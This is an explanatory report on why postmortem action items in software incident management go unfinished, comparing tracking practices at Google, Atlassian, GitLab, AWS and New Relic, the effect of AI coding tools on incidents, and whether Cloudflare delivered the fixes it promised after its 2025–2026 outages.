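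In the abstract of their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025), two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, agree that naive metrics can do more harm than good. But they argue that because businesses run on metrics, engineers can't simply tell managers not to measure and have to offer something better. They are writing about incident counts and recovery times, but the argument applies equally to completion rates, since a manager can take a naive rate from the tracker if engineers don't supply a better one.

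In *Incident metrics pulse*, an incident.io survey with no stated sample size, the most common ways to track follow-ups were to measure completion time, the overall percentage completed, or both. But nearly half of all respondents said their incident metrics led to no action.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Chapman objects to targets but still recommends following trends and looking into outliers. A company can track its completion rate this way as long as nobody's bonus depends on it. It can also publish figures that make distortion easier to spot. If a team splits its items, the number of items per postmortem goes up. If it avoids hard ones, the share of high-risk items probably goes down. If it closes tickets early, testing finished items will turn up some that don't work.

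### The least a company should publish

Some companies already explain their incident metrics in public. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page of the software company's handbook, defines its measures, says which incidents they cover and lists four targets. Three of them concern how quickly staff mitigate incidents, and the fourth is the share of serious incidents that the company detects itself. None concerns the work that follows. For a completion rate to mean something to an outsider, a company would need to publish at least:

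- how many incidents were serious enough to require a postmortem, and how many got one;
- how many action items came out of them, over what period, and whether that includes work finished before the review;
- how many of those items were done, partly done, rejected, merged or still open at a fixed age, such as 90 days;
- the same counts for high-risk items alone;
- what "done" means, who decides, and how many finished items someone else has tested.

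The team in the first example could report all of this in a short paragraph: "From January to March we had 50 serious incidents and held postmortems for 40. They produced 100 action items, not counting work we had finished before the review. Ninety days after we created each item, 40 were in use, 10 were rejected and 50 were open, with none merged or partly done. Of the 20 high-risk items, 12 were in use, 1 was rejected and 7 were open. Owners decide when a change is in use. Engineers from another team tested 20 of the 40 finished items, and 15 worked."

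## Why do action items go unfinished?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the action items a company finished with the ones it didn't, which could show whether the unfinished ones more often lacked an owner, for instance, or belonged to another team. Most of the evidence is testimony from engineers and from companies that sell incident software. Several of their explanations recur across companies, but nobody has measured how many unfinished items each one accounts for.

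### After the service is back

The most familiar explanation is that other work comes first. J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, wrote in ACM Queue in 2019 that fixes "once thought so critical" can be neglected in favor of a promised feature or a big platform migration (moving a company's software onto new underlying systems). Another serious incident can also draw attention away from the first. Google's workbook tells teams with recurring incidents to ask whether the speed of feature work is "trumping reliability fixes".

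Competition from other work is a plausible reason that action items go unfinished, and people with no incident software to sell repeatedly cite it. But completed items also compete with other work, so competition alone can't explain why the ferry company finished its payment alert and left the stand-in processor unchanged.

Urgency also fades. In the undated *Why post-mortem action items die*, incident.io writes that once a service is running again, the postmortem can "feel like the finish line". Google's open P1 and P3 items are similar in age, which fits this explanation. But their ages would also be similar if the remaining P1 items were the hardest ones, which take a long time however much people care about them.

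### The last ten minutes of the meeting

Some action items are easy to drop later because nobody estimated their cost or argued for them during the review. Reed describes a typical one-hour meeting in which, with ten minutes left, the group turns to how it will make "100 percent" sure that the failure never happens again. Some of the suggestions are expensive, of doubtful value and would be laughed at in another setting, but everyone nods. Someone photographs the whiteboard and the group leaves.

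Reed offers this as a pattern that readers will recognise and gives no counts. Great Circle has observed that teams write fewer and better items if they wait a day, which supports it. Reed also collected postmortem templates from across the industry. The most common type often serves to record that the company "did something" about an incident, whether or not anyone follows through. If managers are satisfied once a list exists, teams have little reason to write it carefully.

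### Google's list of common errors

Besides lack of follow-up, Lunney and colleagues list nine common errors in action items. Five of them can keep work from getting done:

- The plan contains only long or unrealistic projects.
- The plan gives work to another team without discussing it with that team.
- The plan aims to eliminate the failure, although a quicker fix could limit the harm.
- The plan considers only the latest incident, and so may duplicate work already under way elsewhere.
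- An item has no owner.

The other four errors mostly make a finished item less useful. A new alert may catch only an exact repeat of the failure. A fix may treat a symptom, focus on a person's mistake instead of the system, or add a check at the last step before release when an earlier one would have taken less effort. The list draws on long experience at one company, but Lunney and colleagues don't say how often each error occurs or how many items go unfinished because of it.

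They also write that no amount of follow-up will help with items too vague to complete. Google's workbook criticizes "Improve" and "Make better" in a deliberately bad example, and incident.io says tired people write "improve monitoring" because it feels complete enough. *Post-Incident Ops*, in which the security company Abnormal AI presents a tool for this work, describes good intentions that turn into "empty tickets". But vague wording can also make an item too easy to close, since an owner who wants to be rid of "improve monitoring" can adjust one alert and mark the ticket done.

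The argument against plans made only of long projects rests mainly on reasoning rather than data. If every item takes a year, the team will probably not have finished any of them by the next outage. But a team that plans only small fixes could complete them all without ever building a sturdier system.

### Work that nobody agreed to do

Engineers and vendors agree that items without owners tend to stay undone. Lunney and colleagues call leaving out the owner the "surest way" to ensure that an item is never completed. PagerDuty's guide requires clear owners, and incident.io argues that an item owned by a whole team effectively belongs to nobody. But cause and effect are hard to separate. People volunteer for work they think is worthwhile, so an item may lack an owner because nobody believed in it, in which case assigning one would change little.

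An item can also have an owner who never agreed to it. Lunney and colleagues call this tossing work "over the wall". Suppose a separate team builds the ferry company's phone app, and nobody from that team came to Wednesday's meeting. A few days later, the team finds a ticket to attach a unique number to each purchase. The people who wrote it don't know the app's code or the team's schedule, and the team has already planned its next three months. The fix is then likely to reach the website but not the app. Only Google's engineers describe this cause directly, but the reasoning is strong, since the people who wrote the ticket have no say over the other team's time.

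Other fixes need more authority than anyone in the meeting has. Incident.io's examples include hiring more engineers and changing how teams own parts of the system. An engineer can't do either alone, so the item stays open until a manager takes it up. This evidence comes from one vendor's experience with its customers.

### What engineers get rewarded for

Google's workbook warns that a company that rewards engineers for writing postmortems, but not for closing the action items, risks an "unvirtuous cycle" of postmortems that stay open. A postmortem has a named author, takes days to write and may be read by the whole company. The workbook suggests praising postmortems in company emails and letting authors present their lessons. Completing the action items takes much longer and often falls to other people, and the benefit is that an outage doesn't happen.

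An engineer with a spare week before a performance review may therefore gain more by writing up another incident than by finishing a test listed as an action item in the last postmortem. The new postmortem adds several items to the backlog. Google describes this as a risk but gives no data on how often it happens, so the claim rests on plausible reasoning from a company with long experience of postmortems.

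### When it makes sense to leave an item undone

The ferry company's stand-in processor still responds immediately, six months after the company promised to slow it down. The company may have neglected the item, or it may have made a sensible decision to leave it undone and not recorded it. Incident.io considers low risk and high effort a valid reason for leaving an item undone, as long as the team says so openly.

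Suppose the work would take $30,000 of engineers' time and would prevent this kind of failure for three years, after which the company will replace its booking software. A repeat would cost $60,000 in refunds, lost sales and staff time. The expected loss in a year is the chance of a repeat that year multiplied by $60,000:

| Chance of a repeat each year | Expected loss per year | Expected loss over three years | Worth spending $30,000? |
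|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,000 | $9,000 | No |
| 10% | $6,000 | $18,000 | No |
| 20% | $12,000 | $36,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $24,000 | $72,000 | Yes |

The fix breaks even at a yearly chance of 30,000 / (3 × 60,000), or 16.7%, which is about one repeat every six years.

The company doesn't know the chance that precisely. If it has had one such failure in four years, the simplest estimate is 25% a year, which is high enough to justify the fix. But one failure is very little data. If failures happen at random and at a steady rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from less than 1% to about 75%, so the company's record is consistent with either decision. People's estimates probably also fall as they forget the incident, even though the software hasn't changed. A team that postpones the decision for six months may reject a fix that it would have approved in the first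 week.

Finishing one item can make another less valuable. If the payment alert now lets engineers restore the service in ten minutes instead of fifty-five, a repeat might cost only $15,000. Even with a 25% chance of a repeat each year, the expected loss over three years is $11,250, and the company can reasonably leave the stand-in unfinished. Google's priorities reflect part of this, but not the cost of the fix.

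Whether a team makes a fix also depends on who bears the costs. The booking team bears the full $30,000 cost of the fix, in time it can't spend on its own features. Most of the $60,000 cost of an incident falls on others, including the finance staff who make the refunds and the support desk that takes the calls. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. Suppose the team's own share is $10,000. At a 40% yearly chance of an incident, the team expects to lose $12,000 over three years, so it declines the fix, although the company could expect to save $72,000. Customers who paid twice on Friday and were refunded on Monday also went without their money over the weekend, which the $60,000 may not include. Reed studied one company that lets teams decline fixes and accept small outages, even though the outages may affect others.

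A team that records why it rejected an item gives others a chance to object, which they don't get when the item is left in the backlog without explanation, even if leaving it undone is the right choice.

### Do AI coding tools add to the backlog?

AI coding tools could lengthen the backlog by causing more incidents, or shorten it by giving engineers more time to finish action items. No published study appears to have counted postmortem action items before and after a company adopted such tools, so the evidence is indirect.

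The largest set of records comes from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Its 2026 report, *The Acceleration Whiplash*, covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and tasks completed per developer rose by 33.7%. The number of in-progress tasks with no activity for at least a week rose by 26%.

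With those changes, a team that used to create 100 action items and complete 40 would create 158 and complete about 53, if its new items increased in line with incidents and its completed items in line with tasks. Its completion rate would fall from 40% to 34%, and its unfinished items would rise from 60 to about 104, even though the team was doing more work. Nobody has tested whether action items do follow incidents and tasks in this way.

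Faros's figures also don't establish that AI tools caused the increase in incidents, because much else may have changed over the two years in which AI use grew. Faros left out measures that had no statistically significant link to AI use. Its most striking figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request (a code change that a developer submits for review), is hard to reconcile with the others. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. The figures may come from different groups of teams.

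The data also don't show that faster releases are the cause. In the tenth of the data that records releases, teams released software about 11% less often when AI use was high. But incident.io claims in *Why PagerDuty wasn't built for the rate at which engineering teams now ship code* (2026) that AI tools lead to more releases and therefore more incidents. The article urges readers to switch from a competitor and offers no incident counts. Cortex, a third vendor, reports a 23.5% rise in incidents per pull request in *Engineering in the Age of AI* (2026), but it doesn't say how many organisations it measured and it had no comparison group.

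Surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also link AI to instability. Google (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and found that those who used and trusted AI more reported faster but less stable delivery. In the 2024 survey, AI use was associated with slower and less stable delivery. In September 2026, *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) still called it unclear whether AI speeds up delivery, destabilises it or does both. Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, some tied to AI coding tools, according to a Financial Times story quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer.

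Engineers who save time by using AI to write code may not spend that time on the backlog. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes engineers who spend much of it checking what the AI wrote, and according to Google's 2025 survey report, some employers have responded to the extra capacity by expecting more output.

The best evidence that AI helps with neglected work comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models and coding tools. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that they would never have done 27% of the work they used its Claude models for, such as tedious testing and documentation, without Claude. In separate usage records from the company's coding tool, Claude Code, 8.6% of tasks fixed "papercuts", minor problems that staff say they would normally put off. The 27% is self-reported, and neither figure counts action items. But adding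 an alert or a missing test is similar work, and coding tools have become more capable since the survey.

Vendors now sell tools to help complete action items. Atlassian offers agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, which search a backlog for well-defined items without an owner and propose code for them. In a demonstration by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an agent uses an incident analysis to propose a fix for a person to approve. Neither company gives a completion rate. Such agents seem most likely to help with small, clearly worded items. They can't decide which team should own a component or persuade another team to change its plans.

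Cheaper work also makes more fixes worthwhile. If an AI tool cut the cost of slowing down the stand-in processor from $30,000 to $6,000, the break-even chance would fall from 16.7% to 3.3% a year, and the company might have to reconsider a fix it had sensibly declined. An engineer would still need to review the code, though, and in Faros's data the median wait for a first review rose 156.6% as teams used more AI.

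## Which ways of tracking, assigning and scheduling action items help?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of ways to get action items done, or even a clean before-and-after measurement of one. Several companies publicly describe their procedures, which range from advice on wording to a ban on other work until a team has dealt with the cause of its last incident. GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store and share code, also publishes some of its results.

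### Wording and ownership

Lunney and colleagues want every item at Google to be actionable, specific and bounded. An actionable item starts with a verb and leads to a useful result, such as "Enumerate the list of critical dependencies" rather than "Investigate dependencies". A specific item covers as little as possible. For example, the team might write that the address form must handle invalid postal codes safely, rather than "Fix the issue that caused the outage". A bounded item has a recognisable end.

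In *Why Do Post-Mortem Action Items Fail?* (2026), Incident.io rejects "review", "explore" and "investigate" as verbs for action items. It advises teams to ask what decision a review would lead to and make that decision the item. This is hard to follow when nobody knows the cause yet, but a team can still set a bounded task, such as finding out by Friday whether the phone app retries failed payments and writing the answer in the ticket.

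Companies agree that every action item needs an owner, but not on whether the owner should be a person or a team. Incident.io insists on a named individual. PagerDuty gives items to the team that runs the affected service. If ownership is unclear, PagerDuty settles it in the postmortem meeting, with every team that might own the item present. Google's engineers recommend always naming someone, even if that person's main task is to find a better owner. A company could record both a person and a team, since an individual is easier to remind but may change jobs before the item is done.

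An action item assigned to another team needs that team's agreement. Google's engineers recommend involving the other team in drafting the postmortem, asking it to commit to a time frame, and taking any conflict to senior managers. PagerDuty invites the product and engineering managers who set a team's priorities to the postmortem meeting. It reports that this improves accountability, but gives no figures.

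### Google's priorities and charts

Google requires a postmortem for a user-visible incident to include a P0 or P1 action item. Both priorities are reserved for items that directly address a root cause, so a team can't satisfy the rule with a minor improvement to a dashboard. But the rule only requires the team to list the item, so a team can comply when it publishes the postmortem and then leave the item open for a year.

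Lunney and colleagues suggest setting a target for how long action items take to close and investigating those that take much longer. They also suggest filing each item as a bug or a feature request, whichever the team tracks more strictly. Vice-presidents and directors regularly review postmortems to make sure that the important items get attention, and owners close items they will never have time for.

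A team can also follow a single postmortem on a burndown chart, which compares how many items are left each day with how many the team planned to have left. Google's example is a team that planned to finish 20 items in 21 days but took 25. At an even pace, it would have had about 10 items left on day 10. With 14 left, it would have known 11 days before the deadline that it was falling behind, in time to ask for help or drop something. A completion rate would have shown the delay only at the deadline on day 21, and by day 25 it would have been 100%.

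Google also used its data to draw attention to old P1 items, but Lunney and colleagues don't report whether engineers then finished them sooner, so the example isn't evidence that charts speed up the work.

### Atlassian's approvals and eight-week deadline

Atlassian's *Incident Management Handbook* (2019) sets out a procedure that continues after the meeting:

1. The postmortem's owner asks the responsible engineering managers to commit to dates. Atlassian does this after the meeting because the people in the room can't see all the other work competing for time.
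2. The owner makes sure that each item has a ticket in the backlog of the team that will do it. A link from the postmortem marks the ticket as a "Priority Action" if it significantly reduces the risk, or an "Improvement Action" if not.
3. Approvers, usually managers responsible for the service, confirm that the priority actions are an acceptable way to address the root cause. They often ask for more.
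4. Reminders and reports follow the significant items until they are complete.

Atlassian's 2019 handbook gives an eight-week deadline for significant action items "in most cases". That wording allows for other limits, and some accounts of Atlassian's process mention four weeks, but the handbook confirms only the eight. Atlassian describes no penalty for missing the deadline. According to Atlassian's *How to run a blameless postmortem*, a division's head of engineering, who has the authority to move other work aside, approves the conclusions and prioritises the actions.

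The two kinds of link let Atlassian count incidents instead of items. Its teams use many separate copies of Jira, so the company built a tool that follows the links and records the state of each ticket in a database. Managers can then see which incidents still have an unaddressed cause. If a team finishes a postmortem's nine improvement actions but not its one priority action, Atlassian still counts the incident as a risk, even though 90% of the items are complete.

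Each Atlassian postmortem also includes a "backlog check", in which the owner has to say whether anything already in the backlog would have prevented the incident or made it much less harmful, and if so, why nobody had done it. A few years of answers would show how often neglected work leads to an outage, but Atlassian doesn't appear to have published them.

Atlassian cites an outage as evidence that its postmortems work. An engineer's mistake in a configuration file took the whole company down for 45 minutes, and the company later added an automatic check that the file works before any system loads it. Atlassian completed a good fix, but the example doesn't show that approvals or deadlines were the reason.

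### GitLab's deadlines

GitLab did not always set deadlines for action items, which it calls corrective actions. An employee noted in an undated ticket, *Create Corrective Action SLA*, that GitLab labelled these items but did not track their delivery against a time limit. The company now has one of the most detailed public procedures for handling them.

Under GitLab's *Incident Follow Up Issues*, software creates a ticket for each item. The incident lead, who coordinated the response, reviews the tickets within one business day and moves each to the team that will do the work. Once a week, another team looks for tickets that nobody has sorted. Items that need urgent attention carry the label "infradev", and GitLab's *Issue Triage* gives them these deadlines:

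| Severity of the item | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week |
| 2 | 30 days |
| 3 | 60 days |
| 4 | 90 days |

The severity in this table is that of the action item, based on the risk of leaving the problem unfixed. It can be higher or lower than the severity of the incident. For example, a brief incident can expose a dangerous fault.

GitLab's *Engineering Workflow* addresses several of the reasons that action items stall. Product managers rank items labeled "infradev" in the same backlog as new features, so they weigh the two against each other directly. Each item should be small enough for a single team, which excludes vague proposals and large architectural problems. The ticket should explain how to check whether the problem still exists, because an unrelated change sometimes fixes it. When someone resolves an item, its author or another suitable person confirms the fix before closing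 the ticket. A team can ask to remove the label from a severity 3 or 4 item, with reasons, but nobody may remove it from a severity 1 or 2 item.

GitLab's penalty for missing a deadline is mild. According to its *Security labeled issues in Infrastructure*, GitLab notifies the ticket's author and adds a label to the ticket recording the miss. Software now creates many of these tickets, so unless GitLab has changed this rule, some notifications may go to accounts that nobody monitors.

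GitLab's published counts are the closest thing to outcome data for any of these practices, and they conflict. In GitLab's *Development Department Performance Indicators*, fewer than five infradev items were past due, which met the target of five or fewer. In GitLab's *Performance Indicators*, which covers a department with different boundaries, the "starting point" was 49 against a target of 20, with numerous items past due. Neither page is dated, so the two can't be read as before and after. The second page also labels its measure "open" items but defines it as past-due items, so the 49 could be a count of either.

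GitLab's *Weekly Reliability (SRE) Team Newsletter* (2025) listed 143 open corrective actions in early November 2025, some of which may have been only a day old. Calculating a completion rate would also require the number of corrective actions GitLab created and the number it completed.

A change in definition makes a trend even harder to interpret. GitLab used to treat "corrective action" and "infradev" as synonyms. Sylva separated them in *Refine the definition of the Infradev process*, so that only urgent items need the infradev label. If the number of overdue infradev items fell after that, it could be because fewer items had a deadline. One passage on the follow-up page also reserves the label for urgent items, while another applies it to all items.

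### Review by senior managers

AWS relies heavily on senior managers' attention. *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, published by AWS, presents its review process, Correction of Error, as a standard way to analyse an incident and avoid a repeat. The process was still in use in December 2025, when Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025) criticised its name.

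In *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (5)*, a manager describes being terrified while presenting at a weekly operations meeting two months after joining AWS. The audience included much of the senior engineering leadership and 200 to 300 other managers and engineers. In 2017, AWS engineers told Increment that management spun a "chore wheel" each week to pick a service at random for review at the meeting. The engineers called the method incredibly effective but gave no figures.

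The wheel can influence even teams it rarely picks. If it held 150 services, a given service would have about a 29% chance of being picked in a year, but every team would have a reason to be ready each week. However, an engineer who is afraid of the audience may leave out details or promise fixes that sound impressive.

In the weekly meeting described in GitLab's *Infrastructure Platforms SaaS Health Review*, staff look at how many preventative actions are unfinished but don't discuss individual ones. More senior managers review the trend for each group or department in monthly and quarterly meetings. Totals can reveal that a team is overloaded, but they can also hide one dangerous item among dozens of minor ones.

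GitLab also checks the quality of the list of action items before any work begins. Under its *Incident Review*, an experienced colleague called a "Bar Raiser" must approve each review, and asks, for example, whether the items address how a faulty change got past testing. GitLab expects teams to close each review within five working days, but a review can close once each item has a team, so teams can close every review on time without finishing any of the items.

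### Stopping other work

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, had the strictest rule. In 2017, its vice-president of engineering, Matthew Flaming, told the magazine Increment about a policy called "Don't Repeat Incidents". If an incident broke the company's commitments on service quality, the responsible team could merge code into the main version of its software only if it addressed the root cause. If a full fix was not feasible, the team could instead take reasonable steps to make a repeat less likely or less severe. Flaming said the rule meant engineers did not have to decide whether reliability or other work came first.

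The rule gives a team that is little affected by an outage more reason to fix the root cause. The ferry company's booking team, for example, would be unable to release its own features until it had slowed down the stand-in processor. The rule might not get the other action items done, though, because the team could merge code again once it had addressed the root cause, even if it had not written the payment alert.

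An argument in Atlassian's handbook against approval gates that slow every change also applies to such a halt. Gates reduce incidents in the short term, but waiting changes pile up and then go out in larger, riskier batches. A two-day halt might cause little trouble, but after six weeks the team could have a lot of untested work to merge at once and a strong reason to pass off a quick patch as a fix.

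New Relic does not appear to have said publicly whether it still applies the rule, and Flaming gave no figures on repeat incidents before and after it.

A related method is the error budget, the amount of failure that a company will tolerate in a given period. Under the strictest policies, a team that has used up its budget stops releasing features until the service recovers. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95% availability over 28 days, which allows about 20 minutes of failure. GitLab converts the percentage of operations that fail or are too slow into the same percentage of the 28 days, so a feature with 0.25% of its operations failing or too slow has used about 101 minutes.

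GitLab's policy is gentler than a halt:

- A group that spends 20 minutes or less has only to understand where they went.
- Above 20 minutes, the group commits to reliability work and feature development becomes secondary.
- After three months in a row above the limit, GitLab may impose further restrictions on features.

Managers can also grant exceptions. They gave one group a temporary target of 99.79%, or a budget of about 85 minutes, partly so that it could concentrate on a long-term project. The policy was still in effect in January 2026, when GitLab's monthly report *2026-01* (2026) listed the groups over budget. GitLab's *DevOps Engineering* lists "Feature Change Lock status" on the agenda of a weekly meeting. The name suggests that GitLab can also freeze features, but the agenda doesn't show how often it does.

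Error budgets are a poor way to get action items completed, because they track failures rather than unfinished items. A team with six overdue items can keep building features if it has few failures that month. A budget also misses any failure it wasn't set up to count. GitLab's counts server errors and responses slower than a set limit, which is five seconds by default. The ferry company's software showed customers a payment failure message within about two seconds, so if it did not log those messages as server errors, the incident would have used none of a budget like GitLab's.

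### What software now automates

Most commercial automation for action items handles record-keeping. Datadog lets engineers create a follow-up from Slack during an incident and export it to Jira afterwards. The basic export works in one direction, so if an engineer closes the Jira ticket, the incident record may still show the item as open. Exporting through another Datadog product keeps both records up to date. FireHydrant offers a view of incidents with outstanding follow-ups, as described in its *Get Smarter With Every Incident*.

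Software can also check action items against deadlines, as GitLab's does for infradev items in several projects, though not yet in all of them. Incident.io recommends that the incident's owner also follow up with a short message after two weeks, and that the team spend two minutes on open items whenever it plans its next work. It also advises telling everyone when a finished item prevents an outage. These habits take little time, but incident.io offers no data on whether they raise completion rates.

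AI models can now draft action items. FireHydrant's product generates follow-up tasks from the incident's records. In an AWS demonstration, a model drafts the impact statement, chain of causes, action items and summary from a person's description of what happened. This saves writing time but may lengthen the list of action items.

GitLab uses models later, after people have decided what to do. When a new corrective action arrives, the program described in GitLab's *Incident Automation (inc-automate)* looks up the incident and searches the responders' conversation for context. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes an explanation into the ticket, another Claude model chooses the service and team labels, and the program notifies the team's manager. This could help with a ticket that would otherwise reach a team with no explanation, like the one for the ferry company's phone app. A manager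 may still put a clear ticket at the bottom of the backlog, and GitLab has not published whether the program affects completion.

The program leaves the fix to an engineer. The coding agents from Atlassian and AWS propose the fix, but no vendor has published what share of action items its agents carry through to a deployed change.

### Ranking the practices

The table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they get more action items done. All of the evidence is weak, and the order of neighbouring rows is debatable.

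| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear wording and an owner who has agreed to the work | Similar advice from several companies with long experience | No counts |
| 2 | Deadlines based on risk, with automatic checks | GitLab's counts of overdue items | The counts conflict and have no comparison group |
| 3 | Progress charts and senior review | Lunney and colleagues report that tracking exposed old urgent items | No report of what happened next |
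| 4 | Halting or limiting other work | One executive's account in Increment, and a clear incentive | No figures on completion or side effects |
| 5 | Automatic reminders and drafted tickets | Vendors' descriptions of their products | No outcome data |

Halting merges may well be the most powerful practice on the list despite its low rank, since a team can't easily ignore it. Clear wording ranks first mainly because it takes little effort, many practitioners recommend it, and a team can hardly finish a task with no defined end. Those recommendations aren't all independent, however, because Atlassian copied its advice on wording from Google.

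A company could test most of these practices itself. For example, it could introduce reminders for a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare completion rates after 90 days. If teams normally complete 40% of items, it would need roughly 390 items in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The real number would be higher because items from the same team tend to have similar outcomes. A company that creates 100 items a quarter would need about two years to run this test. It could detect a rise to 60% with about 100 items in each half, or six months' worth, so a small company would do best to start with the practice it expects to make the biggest difference.

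## Do companies finish the fixes they promise in public?

Outsiders can't read a company's tickets, but they can look for later reports on each fix listed in a published postmortem. Cloudflare and Microsoft have published enough to make this possible for some of their largest outages. Both reported completing most of the main fixes, in some cases later than planned. For Microsoft's more ordinary incidents, there is often no public report on whether the promised fixes were completed.

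### Two Cloudflare outages in three weeks

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019. One part of its software estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot, using a file of traits that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes. A change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it past a limit in the software. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

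Cloudflare's chief executive published a postmortem the same day. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, listed four fixes:

- Check the configuration files that Cloudflare generates itself as strictly as input from users.
- Add more global kill switches, which turn off a feature across the whole network.
- Stop error reports from using up the servers' resources.
- Review how each module of the core proxy, the software that handles every request, behaves when something goes wrong.

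None of Cloudflare's four promised fixes had a deadline or a named owner, and two had no clear point at which they would be finished. Cloudflare could say it had added "more" kill switches after adding one, and it could complete a review without changing anything.

The second outage came seventeen days later, on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the main change gradually, but the change didn't work with an internal testing tool. Engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The new setting triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

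Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the changes it had planned since November would have helped, but that it had "not finished deploying them yet". These changes went beyond the four public fixes. Cloudflare described them as ways to keep a single update from causing widespread harm, and had explained them directly to hundreds of customers. The most important one, releasing settings changes gradually, is not on the November list. The list did promise more kill switches, but engineers used a kill switch to turn off the testing tool on 5 December.

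The 17 days between the outages was a short time to rebuild how a global network receives its settings. PagerDuty gives its own teams 15 days for the most urgent items, but Cloudflare needed about five months for this work. A temporary rule against non-urgent use of the system that delivers settings instantly might have prevented the second outage with little disruption. Cloudflare took a stronger step only after that outage, when it locked down all changes to its network until it had better ways to reverse them.

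### The Code Orange programme

In its postmortem of 5 December, Cloudflare promised a detailed breakdown of all its resilience projects before the end of the following week. It published the breakdown, *Code Orange* (2025), on 19 December, about a week late, and left out some of the internal work.

A "Code Orange" at Cloudflare is a project that takes priority over everything else, with teams pausing other work as necessary. This one had three parts:

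- Release every change of settings gradually, and reverse it automatically if it causes trouble, as Cloudflare already did with new software.
- Review and test how the systems that handle traffic behave when they fail.
- Improve emergency access, because in both outages Cloudflare's own security systems had kept engineers from tools they needed.

Cloudflare set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for all three and expected to finish most of the work earlier.

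The first part dealt with an old weakness. An outage in July 2019 also began with a rule that reached the whole network without most of the usual gradual steps, as Willison (2019) noted at the time in *12th July 2019*. Cloudflare had reason to keep a fast route, since it needs to block new attacks quickly, but it had known for more than six years that the route was risky.

Work on the programme then caused an outage. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare released an automated task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle, which staff had previously done by hand. A bug made the task request every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and it began deleting them. About 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, became unreachable before an engineer stopped the task.

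Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task was part of Code Orange. Cloudflare was also building a system to restore earlier settings quickly, but it was not yet in use. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the incident. Part of the problem was that Cloudflare released risky automation before the safeguards that could have limited the effects of a mistake in it. A tracker that counts items as done once they are in use would have counted the task as done on the day it began deleting addresses.

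On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished the Code Orange work "earlier this month". Cloudflare probably wrote the post in April, since that phrase doesn't fit a post published on the first of May. The programme also included a drill on 7 April, so Cloudflare missed its March deadline, probably by a few weeks.

### What Cloudflare delivered

The table compares the fixes that Cloudflare listed immediately after the two outages with what it reported in May.

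| Promised fix | Date of promise | Reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check its own configuration files as strictly as users' input | 18 November | Systems reject a file they can't read and keep using the previous one |
| Add more global kill switches | 18 November | Not mentioned |
| Stop error reports from overwhelming servers | 18 November | Not mentioned |
| Review how all core proxy modules fail | 18 November | Teams reviewed the products that are critical for customers' traffic |
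| Release settings gradually, with health checks and quick reversal | 5 December | Done "in most cases", using a new tool called Snapstone |
| Improve emergency access | 5 December | Backup access for 18 key services, and a drill with more than 200 staff |
| Keep traffic flowing when a configuration file is faulty | 5 December | Systems use the last good file. If there isn't one, they pass or block traffic depending on the product |

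Cloudflare says it fully or largely delivered five of the seven fixes. It may have finished the other two so early that they no longer seemed worth reporting, or it may have dropped them. For example, the December outage may have made adding more kill switches less attractive. If the five count as done, the completion rate is between 71% and 100%.

The promise and the report differ most on gradual release, the most important fix. In December, Cloudflare said that gradual release would cover all production systems by the end of March. In May, it wrote that its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", and that products handling customer traffic now release all configuration changes gradually. The exceptions may be systems that don't handle customer traffic, but Cloudflare doesn't list them.

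The May post also omits the February outage. After that outage, Cloudflare promised a clearer format for requests to its address system, snapshots of settings that it could restore quickly, and an automatic stop when too many addresses disappear at once. It had linked all three to parts of Code Orange, the programme whose completion the May post reports. But Cloudflare claimed only to have finished the work that would have avoided the November and December outages.

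Cloudflare went further than the November list by turning its lessons into mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check new code against them. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the software in November, except in tests and build scripts. The rules are more durable than a single review of existing modules because they also cover future code.

### Cloudflare as the only witness

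Nearly all of this account comes from Cloudflare. No customer, auditor or regulator appears to have checked the fixes and published the result. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to reassure customers, but a repeat of the same failure would expose a false claim.

Companies can also make honest mistakes in their reports. Cloudflare's November postmortem states that most traffic recovered 3 hours and 10 minutes after the outage began, but its December plan gives the length as about 2 hours and 10 minutes. Its February postmortem gives a duration of 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the timeline in the same post shows 5 hours and 7 minutes. The first discrepancy makes Cloudflare look better and the second makes it look worse, so both are probably accidental. Readers can spot them because Cloudflare published detailed timelines. It has not published anything as detailed about the fixes, such as a list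 of the systems that now receive their settings gradually.

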